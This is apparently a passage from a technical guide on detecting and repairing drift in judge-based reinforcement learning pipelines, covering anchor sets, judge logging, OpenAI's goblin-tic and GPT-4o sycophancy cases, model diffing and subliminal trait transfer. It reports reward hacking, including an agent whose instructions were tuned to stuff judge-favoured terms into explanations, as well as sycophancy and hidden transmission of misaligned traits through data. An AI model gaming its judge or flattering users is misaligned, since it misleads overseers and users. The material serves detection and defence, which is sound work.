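| | Agreement on fresh human samples is steady | Agreement on fresh human samples has fallen |
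|---|---|---|
| **Anchor agreement is steady** | Neither check has found a problem. A bias that people share with the judge could still be growing. | The judge is probably the same, but it makes more mistakes on the new answers. The policy may be exploiting its errors, or the answers may have become harder to judge. |
| **Anchor agreement has moved** | The judge has changed but still agrees with people about current answers. Its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. | The judge has changed, and the policy may have changed too. The developer needs the old judge to separate the two. |

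"Steady" means only that the developer has not detected a change. The developer should track both the number and the direction of disagreements on each set.

A change in the raters can look like reward hacking. If new raters are less careful or have different instructions, the judge's agreement with human labels falls on the fresh sample, which they labeled, but stays steady on the anchors, which keep their old labels. To check for this, the developer can mix some anchors into the raters' work without identifying them. If the new labels differ from the stored ones more than raters normally differ from one another, the raters' standard has probably changed.

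When both kinds of agreement have moved, the developer can separate the causes by having the old and new judges score the old and new answers. Suppose the average scores, out of 5, are:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's answers | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| New policy's answers | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The pipeline would report a rise from 3.0 to 3.6. The old judge scores the new policy's answers 0.4 higher than the old policy's. The new judge scores the new answers another 0.2 higher but the old ones only 0.1 higher, so anchors alone would understate the judge's effect on the new answers by half. Human labels are still needed to tell whether the 0.4 is an improvement. It probably is if people also rate the new answers 0.4 higher. If they see no difference, the policy has moved toward something the old judge overrates.

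Old anchors gradually become less like the model's current answers. After a round's comparison, the developer can keep some of the fresh sample as a new group of anchors with its own baseline. The original anchors should stay separate, because adding new answers to them would change their average score even if the judge had not changed. The reference judge needs anchors too, since a change in either judge changes the judge gap.

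### Freezing and logging the judge

The cross-scoring above is possible only if the old judge still exists. If the judge is an open-weight model, the developer can save its weights and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. Developers can request a dated version of a model from a commercial API, but the provider decides how long it stays available. One of Sunkavalli's twelve judges became unavailable partway through the study. It's sensible to have an API judge score the anchors and a sample of each round's answers several times while it is available, and to store the results.

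A dated version can change as well. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months. It detected nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. The rate at Chutes, another provider, was 0.8.

Their test sends a single letter as the prompt and compares the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens. Running it hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices. It can detect much smaller changes than an anchor set can, including a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the test needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how to detect changes from the first output token alone.

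A detected change may come from new hardware or software and have no effect on the judge's verdicts. When the test detects a change, the developer can run the anchors to check whether the scores have moved.

Logs are necessary because the code around a judge can change the results too. In an experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first verdict and the last. But the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first verdict, and it didn't save the raw text or count the failures, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. In a training pipeline with the same rule, a judge update that changed the format of the verdicts could produce thousands of false preferences for the first answer.

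For every judgment, the log should contain the judge's exact version, the full prompt, the settings, the order of the answers, the raw output and the verdict that the program extracted from it. If the extraction failed, the log should also record that and what the program did next. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends versioning the rubrics, thresholds and scoring rules together with the reward model, since they all help determine the reward. With these records, a developer who finds that the anchors' scores have changed can restore one earlier component at a time and rescore the anchors until the cause is clear.

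## Finding drift that no test was written for

A pipeline can pass every check described so far and still produce a model with a strange habit if the habit isn't on any list of biases, both judges score it equally, and it is too rare to turn up in a human sample. To find it, the developer has to compare outputs from two rounds without deciding beforehand what to look for. The best public example of such a search is OpenAI's investigation of why its models kept mentioning goblins.

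### How OpenAI traced the goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clues came from users and a safety researcher. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. The researcher had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to count those too. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

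A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise. This time OpenAI split ChatGPT's traffic by the personality that users had selected. One of these, "Nerdy", came with instructions to use playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which means that the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

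The playful instructions could explain part of this. But the word had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

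The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked the two words during training, with and without that prompt, and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. Rare words would show this pattern if training added about the same amount to their log-odds in every context.

Finally, OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made the model use the words more often, some of those outputs became fine-tuning data, and training on them made the words even more likely.

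GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction not to talk about such creatures unless relevant. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reported that the public saw that instruction first, in a file OpenAI had posted on GitHub.

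OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from a model judge, a conventional reward model or a fixed rule, so the case is only indirect evidence about automated judges. It also does not report the base rate for the words, the number of datasets or how much higher the creature outputs scored. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with the creature outputs scoring higher in 16 of them. If mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward, outputs that mentioned them would score higher in at least 16 of 21 independent datasets about 1.3% of the time. That is unlikely for any one reward, but OpenAI singled this one out because it looked unusual, and the more rewards a team examines, the more likely one is to look unusual by chance.

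The explanation is convincing mainly because the separate findings fit together. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. This supports the idea that its prompt brought out the habit, but not that the reward created it. Retraining a model without the reward would test that directly, but OpenAI reports no such run.

### Users rewarded the drift in GPT-4o

In an earlier case, people supplied the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its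 main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were thinking of tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have quantified their concern. It launched the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

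The A/B tests were a weak check because they used some of the same signal as the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and testing. Human feedback therefore does not prevent drift by itself. The problem is also not limited to thumbs ratings. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found persistent problems with sycophancy, length and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

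In both cases, people sensed a change before any metric showed it. Developers can keep every complaint and vague remark from testers and try to turn each into something a program can count. In the goblin case, one researcher only had to ask for two more words to be counted. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

### Counting words in two versions of the policy

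The goblin investigation started with word counts, then moved to product settings, rewards, and finally training data. A team can follow the same order for any pipeline that stores its outputs and rewards.

The developer gives the same held-out prompts to two versions of the policy and counts how many of each version's answers contain each word or short phrase. The prompts need to match because more questions about fantasy games would raise the count for "goblin" even if the model hadn't changed. OpenAI's 175% figure came from live traffic, so changes in what users asked may account for some of it. An answer that repeats a word still counts only once, so a single story about goblins doesn't distort the total.

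Suppose that "goblin" appears in 2 of every 10,000 answers before a round of training and, after a rise of 175%, in 5.5. These rates are invented. For a rare word and two samples of equal size, the difference measured in standard errors is about

z = (k₂ − k₁) / √(k₁ + k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of answers that contain the word before and after the round.

| Answers from each version | Expected answers with the word | z |
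|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 → 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 20 → 55 | 4.0 |
| 200,000 | 40 → 110 | 5.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 → 550 | 12.8 |

A single planned test at the 5% level requires z to reach 1.96, and 10,000 answers are far too few for that. But in an open search nobody has planned to test "goblin", and a developer who tests 50,000 words at the 5% level can expect up to 2,500 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm for each word and raises the threshold to about 4.9. The z for "goblin" easily exceeds this threshold in a million answers and has about an 80% chance of exceeding it in 200,000.

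Checking many more words and phrases only slightly increases the sample a developer needs. With 5 million words and phrases instead of 50,000 words, the z threshold rises only to 5.7. The harder problem is that many real changes in a large sample are trivial. A word that goes from 1% to 1.1% of answers has a z of about 7 in a million answers, but the change probably doesn't matter. It makes sense to use the threshold to discard noise, then rank the remaining words by how many times more common they have become.

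The developer should also compare each round with the original model, because slow growth can be too small to detect between one round and the next. Suppose a word appears in 2 of every 10,000 answers from the original model and becomes 20% more common each round, and the developer has 200,000 answers from each version. Comparing each round with the one before gives a z-score of only 0.9 to 1.2, but comparing the fifth round with the original model gives 5.0, just over the threshold.

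Some pipelines can't generate hundreds of thousands of answers for a check. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published preliminary results for a method that makes rare changes show up in small samples. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token:

amplified logits = logits after + α · (logits after − logits before)

The developer samples text from the amplified logits. Each token's probability is proportional to its new probability (after training) multiplied by (new probability / old probability)^α. If training raised the chance of choosing "goblin" at some point in a sentence from 0.02% to 0.055%, an α of 5 raises it to about 8%, and a few dozen samples will probably include the word. The method requires the output probabilities of both models. It also exaggerates changes, so the developer still has to measure how often the behaviour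 occurs in ordinary answers.

Word counts miss the structure of an answer. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding superficial patterns in labelled text and applies it to a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. In one subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features such as length and formatting, which no list of words and phrases can express. A program should therefore also measure sentence length and count list items, headings and punctuation marks. In another subset, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant, and the researchers could not tell whether the subset had no surface pattern or had one that their method could not describe. A developer whose own search finds nothing faces the same uncertainty.

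### Splitting the counts by setting and prompt type

A habit that is rare overall may be common in one part of a product, so it is better to sample each part equally than in proportion to its traffic. Suppose again that "goblin" appears in 5.5 of every 10,000 answers, and that two-thirds of the uses come from a part that produces 2.5% of the answers, as in ChatGPT. The rate is then about 147 in 10,000 in that part and 1.9 in 10,000 elsewhere. If the developer samples 2,000 answers from each, the first sample should contain about 29 uses and the second probably none or one. A random sample of 4,000 answers from the whole product would contain about two.

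It helps to split the answers by properties such as system prompt, language, conversation length and task type. Each split adds tests, but testing 50,000 words in each of 20 settings raises the threshold only to about 5.5.

Splitting by prompt type matters because a reward can be biased on some prompts and not on others. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a major benchmark at the time. The model showed no preference for lists on a broad mix of prompts, but it strongly preferred them in answers to how-to questions.

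After finding where a habit is concentrated, the developer should keep tracking it elsewhere. If OpenAI had looked only at responses from the Nerdy personality, it could have retired that personality and assumed the problem was over.

### From a habit to the reward behind it

Reinforcement learning usually produces several answers to each prompt, so the developer can check whether a reward favours a habit without generating new ones. For each prompt where some answers show the habit and others don't, the developer subtracts the average reward of the answers without it from the average reward of those with it, then averages these differences over all such prompts. Comparing answers to the same prompt prevents easy prompts from distorting the result. If the pipeline combines several rewards, the developer must log each one separately, since they can't tell from the total which one favours the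 habit.

This comparison has a weakness in the goblin case. Answers with goblins in them are probably more playful, and OpenAI wanted the Nerdy reward to favour playfulness, so those answers might have scored higher for their playfulness alone. The developer can check by editing the answers, as in the tests for listed biases, to replace each goblin with an equally playful image, and then scoring them again. If the scores drop, the reward favours the creature itself. If they don't, removing the word may just lead the policy to another playful tic, because the reward would still favour playfulness.

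Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy have automated this kind of test and applied it directly to the judge, before a policy has had time to exploit it. A language model takes sampled answers and their rewards and proposes features that might raise the score. Other models rewrite answers with and without each feature. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but make answers worse according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then generates variations on them and tests again. The final round uses new prompts and three different rewriting models.

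From 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidates for that last test, and 10 were statistically clear for both the reward model and Claude. The candidates included ending Python help with "Hope this helps!" and putting three spaces between words, which few developers would have listed as a bias to test. The search found the triple spaces by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the model suggested typos as a feature. The reward model penalized typos, but later variations led to repeated words and then to extra spacing, which it rewarded.

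One candidate feature involved invented quotations from officials. This prompted the researchers to write a broader feature by hand, covering specific false details in answers about events that never happened. The reward model scored answers with such details 2.52 points higher on average, but Claude preferred them only 15.6% of the time.

Because the method uses Claude in place of people, it can't find a bias that Claude shares with the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026), another system, proposes reasons why a reward model preferred one answer to another and checks them with edits. It found six suspicious patterns in 50 pairs, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. *BiasScope* (2026), which is for language-model judges, has a second model insert biases into a dataset to provoke errors from the judge, then tests the candidate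 biases on separate data.

### Finding the habit in the training data

Recycled outputs can preserve a habit after the reward for it is gone, so the developer also has to search the fine-tuning and preference data for the feature, related features, and the kinds of prompt that accompany it. OpenAI's pigeons suggest that the related features can be hard to guess.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched the data of the open model Tulu 3 without a known habit to look for. Their tool passes text through a "reader" language model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the reader's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable idea, such as mentions of dogs. Their autoencoder had about 61,500 labelled features. The reader can process text from any source, so the developer doesn't need access to the model that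 wrote it.

In 10,000 fine-tuning examples, answers tended to contain the word "hope" when the prompt included mathematics, lists or mathematical notation. This was because the dataset's developers had given the model that wrote the answers a formatting instruction to include the sentence "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues tested Tulu 3 and found that it had learned the sentence, which a comparable Llama model never produced. Tulu 3 also used the sentence in some coding answers, especially when the prompt had several parts and a named character. A language model that searched the same data for unexpected patterns did not find this one.

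Like the goblins, the sentence had spread beyond the kind of prompt where training introduced it. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to play the board game Diplomacy with a reward that included 0.02 points per message, and the model learned to send duplicates. It then started writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. So a developer may first notice a habit in a setting where it was never rewarded.

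### Asking a model what has changed

Word counts leave the developer with a long list to interpret. A newer approach is to give a language model pairs of answers from the old and new versions and ask it to describe the differences. *VibeCheck* (2024), an early system of this type, works on small batches of answers and keeps descriptions that help predict which model wrote an answer. By default, it makes three passes with 20 samples in each.

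*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with sparse autoencoders, using two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt, a program groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group in a sentence such as "the new version uses more tables". The second method looks for autoencoder features that are more common in one model's answers.

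A judge then checks each sentence on 500 new prompts. A sentence's *frequency* is the share of prompts on which the behaviour it describes appears in either answer. Its *accuracy* is how often, on those prompts, the behaviour applies more to the model named in the sentence. The two can differ widely. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, "gives harmful advice" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, so a developer who ranked findings by frequency might have skipped the most important one.

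Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The preview version used more structured formatting, and a direct check confirmed that tables appeared in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. The language model tended to describe behaviour in general terms, while the autoencoder method picked out details such as pipe characters. Both methods also missed some changes. The autoencoder method failed to report that the risky-advice model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, so simple counts are worth running first.

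Jiang and colleagues found that using language models alone cost two to eight times as much as using an autoencoder. They also used their autoencoder to track changes in OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation discussed trade-offs more often, and from GPT-4.1 onward the models began ending answers with personalized offers to continue. Comparing outputs can't show whether OpenAI intended those changes.

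A description can also sound right and be useless. Yan and colleagues gathered descriptions of how their Diplomacy model changed over 25 training steps, then tested whether each one helped other language models tell an early passage from a late one. Only 3 of the 14 descriptions from language-model summaries helped, compared with 9 of 20 based on single autoencoder features and 26 of 29 based on groups of related features. Yet three Diplomacy experts had rated the summaries the most helpful of the three kinds. The test's 250-token passages were too short to test descriptions of long-term strategy fairly, but the experts' approval was still a poor guide to a description's predictive value. A developer should check every proposed difference on answers that weren't used to produce it, with a program if possible.

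Developers who have the model's weights can also examine its internals. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains one autoencoder on the original model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature keeps the same meaning throughout training and developers can plot its strength across checkpoints. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that isolates features present in one model and absent from another. One comparison can produce thousands of these features, and only a small fraction may matter. Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but this is speculation because its researchers had tested the tool only on smaller open models from different developers.

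### Changes with no distinctive wording

Omissions are hard to find by counting. If every answer needs one of 10,000 equally common warnings, and the new policy omits each warning a fifth of the time, then in a million answers each warning appears about 100 times before the round and 80 times after it. The z for each drop is about 1.5, so almost none would reach the threshold, although 200,000 answers have lost their warning. A model that compares the old and new answers to each prompt has a better chance of finding the omissions, because it can describe them all in one sentence.

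Both methods may miss changes in judgment or honesty. If the policy starts endorsing weak business plans, its wording will vary with the plan, and a reader will notice the problem only if they know the plan is weak. The comparing model may also share the bias. Commercial judges prefer sycophantic answers, so a model asked to compare two versions of GPT-4o might have described the newer one as warmer rather than more sycophantic. People can help by reading unlabelled pairs of answers from two rounds and describing the differences in their own words before seeing a rubric.

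Drift can also go undetected when the prompts rarely bring it out. Kempf and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman, and neither of their methods detected the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a reason to reveal it, and even on those it did so rarely and inconsistently. The methods did find shorter answers and occasional errors, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but a developer relying on those findings would have missed the more important change.

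Sometimes even the training data contains no readable trace of the drift. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented words or numbers, which a judge then scored. The judge was a copy of the model in training, instructed or fine-tuned to favour one animal, such as elephants. Rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. To isolate the animal's effect, the researchers paired each run with another whose judge favoured a different animal. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the trained model's preference shifted towards its judge's animal.

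The judges' preference for an animal, such as the elephant, affected their scores in ways that no reader would connect with the animal. They favoured invented words that shared letters with its name, and each judge had a slight bias towards larger or smaller numbers. Searching the lists of words and numbers for mentions of the animal would therefore find nothing.

The shifts were small. The relative likelihood of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7% between the paired runs, and in several set-ups the animal the model chose when asked hardly changed. Kim and Choi also report that training with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive text shifted the models' answers somewhat in that direction. They tested two model families and detected no transfer of animal preferences when the judge and the policy came from different families. Using a training judge from a different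 family may therefore reduce this risk, though the policies tested had fewer than 2 billion parameters.

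## Correcting drift and deciding whether to run the next round

Once a check finds drift, the developer can change the judge's instructions, correct its scores, discard doubtful pairs, filter the training data, or return to earlier weights and relabel. Each repair reaches further back than the one before it.

The first four change what later rounds learn from but leave the current policy as it is. In the earlier example, a bonus for closing lists of tips raised the share of answers with such lists from 10% to 33.2% in three rounds, with each policy serving as the next round's reference. If the developer removes the bonus, training multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0) = 1, and the share stays at 33.2%. To return to 10% through the labels, the developer would need a judge that penalized lists by as much in total as the old one rewarded them. If the developer instead used the original model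 as the reference, ideal training under the repaired judge would restore the 10% share in one round, though real training may fall short.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Rewriting the judge's instructions is the easiest repair. It works best when the old instructions caused the bias, as with the line in Yuan and colleagues' prompt that rewarded sounding like an AI assistant. It is less reliable when the bias comes from the judge model itself.

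*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running commercial systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to raise its score. These systems change prompts, not model weights. One of them tuned a judge that rated 54 software repositories from 1 to 5. Initially, the judge's score exactly matched the reference score for 46.3% of the repositories. Four rounds of rubric changes tightened the definitions, capped the score for certain defects and added verification steps, but agreement never rose above 46.3%. The sixth round kept the same rubric but required the judge to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%, from 42.6% in the fifth round.

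The judge matched the reference scores for 25 of the 54 repositories at the start, 23 to 25 during the rubric refinement, and 28 at the end, after the reordering. People had scored only 15 of the repositories, and the reference scores for the other 39 came from a model calibrated on those 15. Each figure comes from a single run, so a small benefit from the rubric changes could have gone unnoticed, and the gain from reordering was only five repositories over the fifth round, or three over the start.

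A judge's instructions can also overfit the items used to tune them. The judge agreed on 12 of the 15 repositories used for tuning, or 80%. If it matched the same 12 in the full test, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Revising the rubric worked better in VeriFine, the driving and navigation system described earlier, where experts reviewed hard cases from each new policy.

### Correcting the scores

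When the developer can measure the feature behind a bias, a program can adjust the judge's scores for it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, did this for length with a method called DICE. Their judge was the policy itself. After a model has trained with DPO, the quantity β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) can serve as a score, because it is high for answers that training made more likely. Ranked this way, the winning answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. DICE subtracts a charge for each character:

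corrected score = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − α · length

A search then finds the α that brings the average length difference between winners and losers closest to zero. At α = 0.023 the difference was −21 characters. One round of training on pairs chosen with different charges gave these results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Charge α | Average answer length | Raw win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
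| 0 | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.046 | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The starting model's length-adjusted win rate was 12.7%, so training without the length penalty had barely improved it. Doubling the penalty made answers too short instead of too long. The full method also mixes in older preference data to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

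DICE corrects only length bias, and its target of zero assumes that better answers are no longer than worse ones. That assumption fails on some tasks, such as the SummEval summaries, where treating length as bias made the ranking worse. A developer with a fresh sample of human judgments can instead choose the α at which the judge picks the longer answer as often as people do.

An average near zero may not be enough either. Qian (2026) balanced lengths across a whole dataset in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, but the trained model's answers still shrank. Debiased DPO, a method Xia and colleagues developed after DICE, uses human labels to correct the loss, so the developer doesn't need to know which feature is causing the problem.

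### Discarding or softening doubtful pairs

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, used disagreement between successive judges as a sign of unreliable labels in self-rewarding training. The current model and the previous one each rank five answers to a prompt. Five answers make ten pairs, and if the two rankings agree on eight of them, the consistency rate C is 0.8. The method averages C over all prompts and trains with

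loss = C · (DPO loss with the judge's labels) + (1 − C) · (DPO loss with the labels reversed)

With C = 0.8, the loss on a pair is lowest when the policy's margin between the two answers is log(0.8/0.2)/β, or about 1.39/β. Training therefore has a stopping point, which ordinary DPO lacks. At C = 0.5, the two terms cancel and the policy learns no preference.

The researchers tested CREAM on five sets of questions with known answers. Llama 3's average accuracy before preference training was 80.2%. Two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised it to 80.7%, and two rounds of CREAM raised it to 83.4%. Llama 2 started at 49.4% and fell to 40.1% under ordinary self-rewarding, but reached 50.5% with CREAM, so CREAM mainly prevented a decline in the weaker model. An external reward model that used the answer labels raised Llama 2 to 59.4%.

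CREAM makes training less confident when successive judges disagree, but it doesn't correct any bias they share. The consistency rate between the last two CREAM models was 0.92, while the accuracy of the self-rewarded rankings stayed at or below 70%. If both judges prefer padded answers, their agreement on those pairs raises the consistency rate. The method also uses a single rate for the whole dataset, so it softens clear verdicts as much as doubtful ones. When Wang and colleagues compared the current judge with the external reward model instead of its predecessor, Llama 2 did better on four of the five tests.

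Throwing out the doubtful pairs has the same weakness. Qian had two instances of one judge model compare each pair, with the answers in opposite orders, and kept only the 307 of 382 pairs on which they agreed. The preferred answer was shorter in 68% of the remaining pairs.

### Is filtering the data enough?

A filter removes text that the developer has learned to recognize, as OpenAI's did with creature words, so that the next model doesn't imitate it. But research on *subliminal learning* suggests that the remaining text can still pass on a trait.

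In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a "student" model on sequences of numbers written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls as well. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), reports that this happened even after the researchers removed references to the trait. Misaligned behaviour can be transmitted in the same way.

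Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. Pipelines that recycle their own outputs usually meet that condition, because each policy is trained from the one that generated its data. Restarting from the original weights still meets it, because the drifted policy was trained from those weights too.

A judge's labels can carry a trait even when a neutral model wrote all the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote number sequences. A copy of that model, acting as the judge, measured how much more likely each sequence became when the judge's instructions said it loved a particular animal, such as cats. The sequences with the largest and smallest increases formed preference pairs. Training a student on these pairs with DPO made it favour cats more than a control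 model did, and reversing the labels made it favour them less. The effect was similar for lions and weak for pandas.

The abstract reports that the effect can strengthen over repeated rounds, and it did for all three animals when the student imitated the preferred sequences. But under DPO, which had produced much larger effects for cats and lions, it weakened in the second round for all three. Results were also weak and inconsistent when the judge chose between sequences by writing its verdict, as judges in most pipelines do. Subtracting the neutral score also isolated the trait to an unusual degree. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the part of the score that all judges shared made up at least 96% of a judge's effect.

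The condition on base models has at least one exception. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), DPO on pairs selected from an existing preference dataset made several different models more sycophantic or misaligned, even though the pairs looked unrelated to those traits. The pairs were chosen to produce this effect, so the experiment shows that it is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens by accident. The paper also offers a test for suspect data, which searches for the system prompt that best explains the preferences and then has a language model predict from that prompt how training would change behaviour.

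A developer who tests only for the filtered habit may also miss a related one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teacher models prompted to favour one trait, such as a colour, often made related traits more likely in their student models.

Researchers disagree about how far all this applies to large training runs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. According to Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper, the traits tested were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees. Filtering is still worth doing for habits that people can see. But when new answers take little compute to generate, dropping everything the drifted policy wrote is safer than cleaning it.

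### Returning to earlier weights and relabelling

Going back is the only one of the five repairs that removes what the policy has already learned. The restart experiments described earlier support it, and Kim and Choi's work gives a reason to replace the labels as well. In two of their set-ups, they removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourite animals. Training otherwise continued as before, and the preference no longer transferred.

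The developer should return to the latest policy that passed a comparison with the original model, since comparisons with the previous round can miss slow drift.

Retraining after a failed round takes less work if the developer has stored the earlier answers. Suppose the policy from round 3 has failed and the policy from round 2 was sound. The round 2 policy wrote the answers used to train round 3, so only their labels need replacing. The developer restores the round 2 weights, relabels those pairs with a corrected judge and trains again. The developer should discard answers written by the failed policy, for the reasons given above. The retrained policy still has any habit that the restored policy already had, and it loses any real improvement from the failed round.

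### Limits that stopped three training attempts

Qian's experiment shows how limits set in advance work in practice. Qian trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to write essays of about 300 characters with less "AI flavor", using DPO on labels from the judge model GLM-5.3-Flash. "AI flavor" is the formulaic quality that Chinese readers notice in model-written text, such as repeated "not only … but even more" phrasing. Every training attempt started from the same weights.

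| Attempt | Training | Median length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 237 | |
| 1 | DPO, 89 pairs | 151 | 83.3% win rate |
| 2 | DPO, 240 pairs | 75 | Rejected: too short |
| 3 | DPO, 90 pairs of nearly equal length | 121 | Rejected: too short |
| 4 | DPO plus fine-tuning, weight 0.3 | 173 | Rejected: style gains lost |
| 5 | DPO plus fine-tuning, weight 0.1 | 156 | 77.1% win rate |

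Attempts 2, 3 and 4 broke limits on length and style that had been registered before training, so they were rejected before Qian spent any effort on blind comparisons. Each attempt started from the same weights, so no changes from a rejected model carried over to the next one. Even training on pairs of nearly equal length led to short answers. Qian attributes this to the judge's preference for a conversational style, which tends to be brief.

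The repair mixed ordinary fine-tuning into DPO:

loss = DPO loss − w · (1/|y|) · log π(y)

Here y is the preferred answer, |y| is its length and w is the weight of the added term. DPO's loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so training can make both less likely as long as the rejected one's probability drops more. The added term rewards the model for making the preferred answer likely, regardless of the rejected one. The preferred answers were samples from the starting model, and imitating them kept the new answers closer to their length. This imitation probably also explains why the larger weight failed, since it pulled the style back towards the starting model's.

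The same judge model that labelled the training pairs also determined the win rates, using only 24 comparisons. The 95% interval for the fifth attempt's win rate was 60% to 92%. When the compared answers differed by no more than 100 characters, the win rate was 68.8%. The judge also still favored shorter answers, picking the shorter one 62% of the time when the two were within 30 characters of each other.

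Qian gives two sets of median lengths, and the accepted fifth model measures 213 characters in the text but 156 in the table. In the text, the third model was rejected as too short at 170 characters, so the fifth would have failed the same limit by the table's figure. A length limit therefore has to specify the prompts and generation settings used to measure length.

### Writing the rule for continuing

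The simplest rule, to continue as long as the score doesn't fall, can let through a round that improved nothing but the score. In another of Wahi's cases, a judge compared an AI agent's explanations of contract problems with the reasons that human reviewers had written. The model that optimized the agent's instructions found that the judge favoured certain terms, and had the agent wrap every explanation in standard wording full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems.

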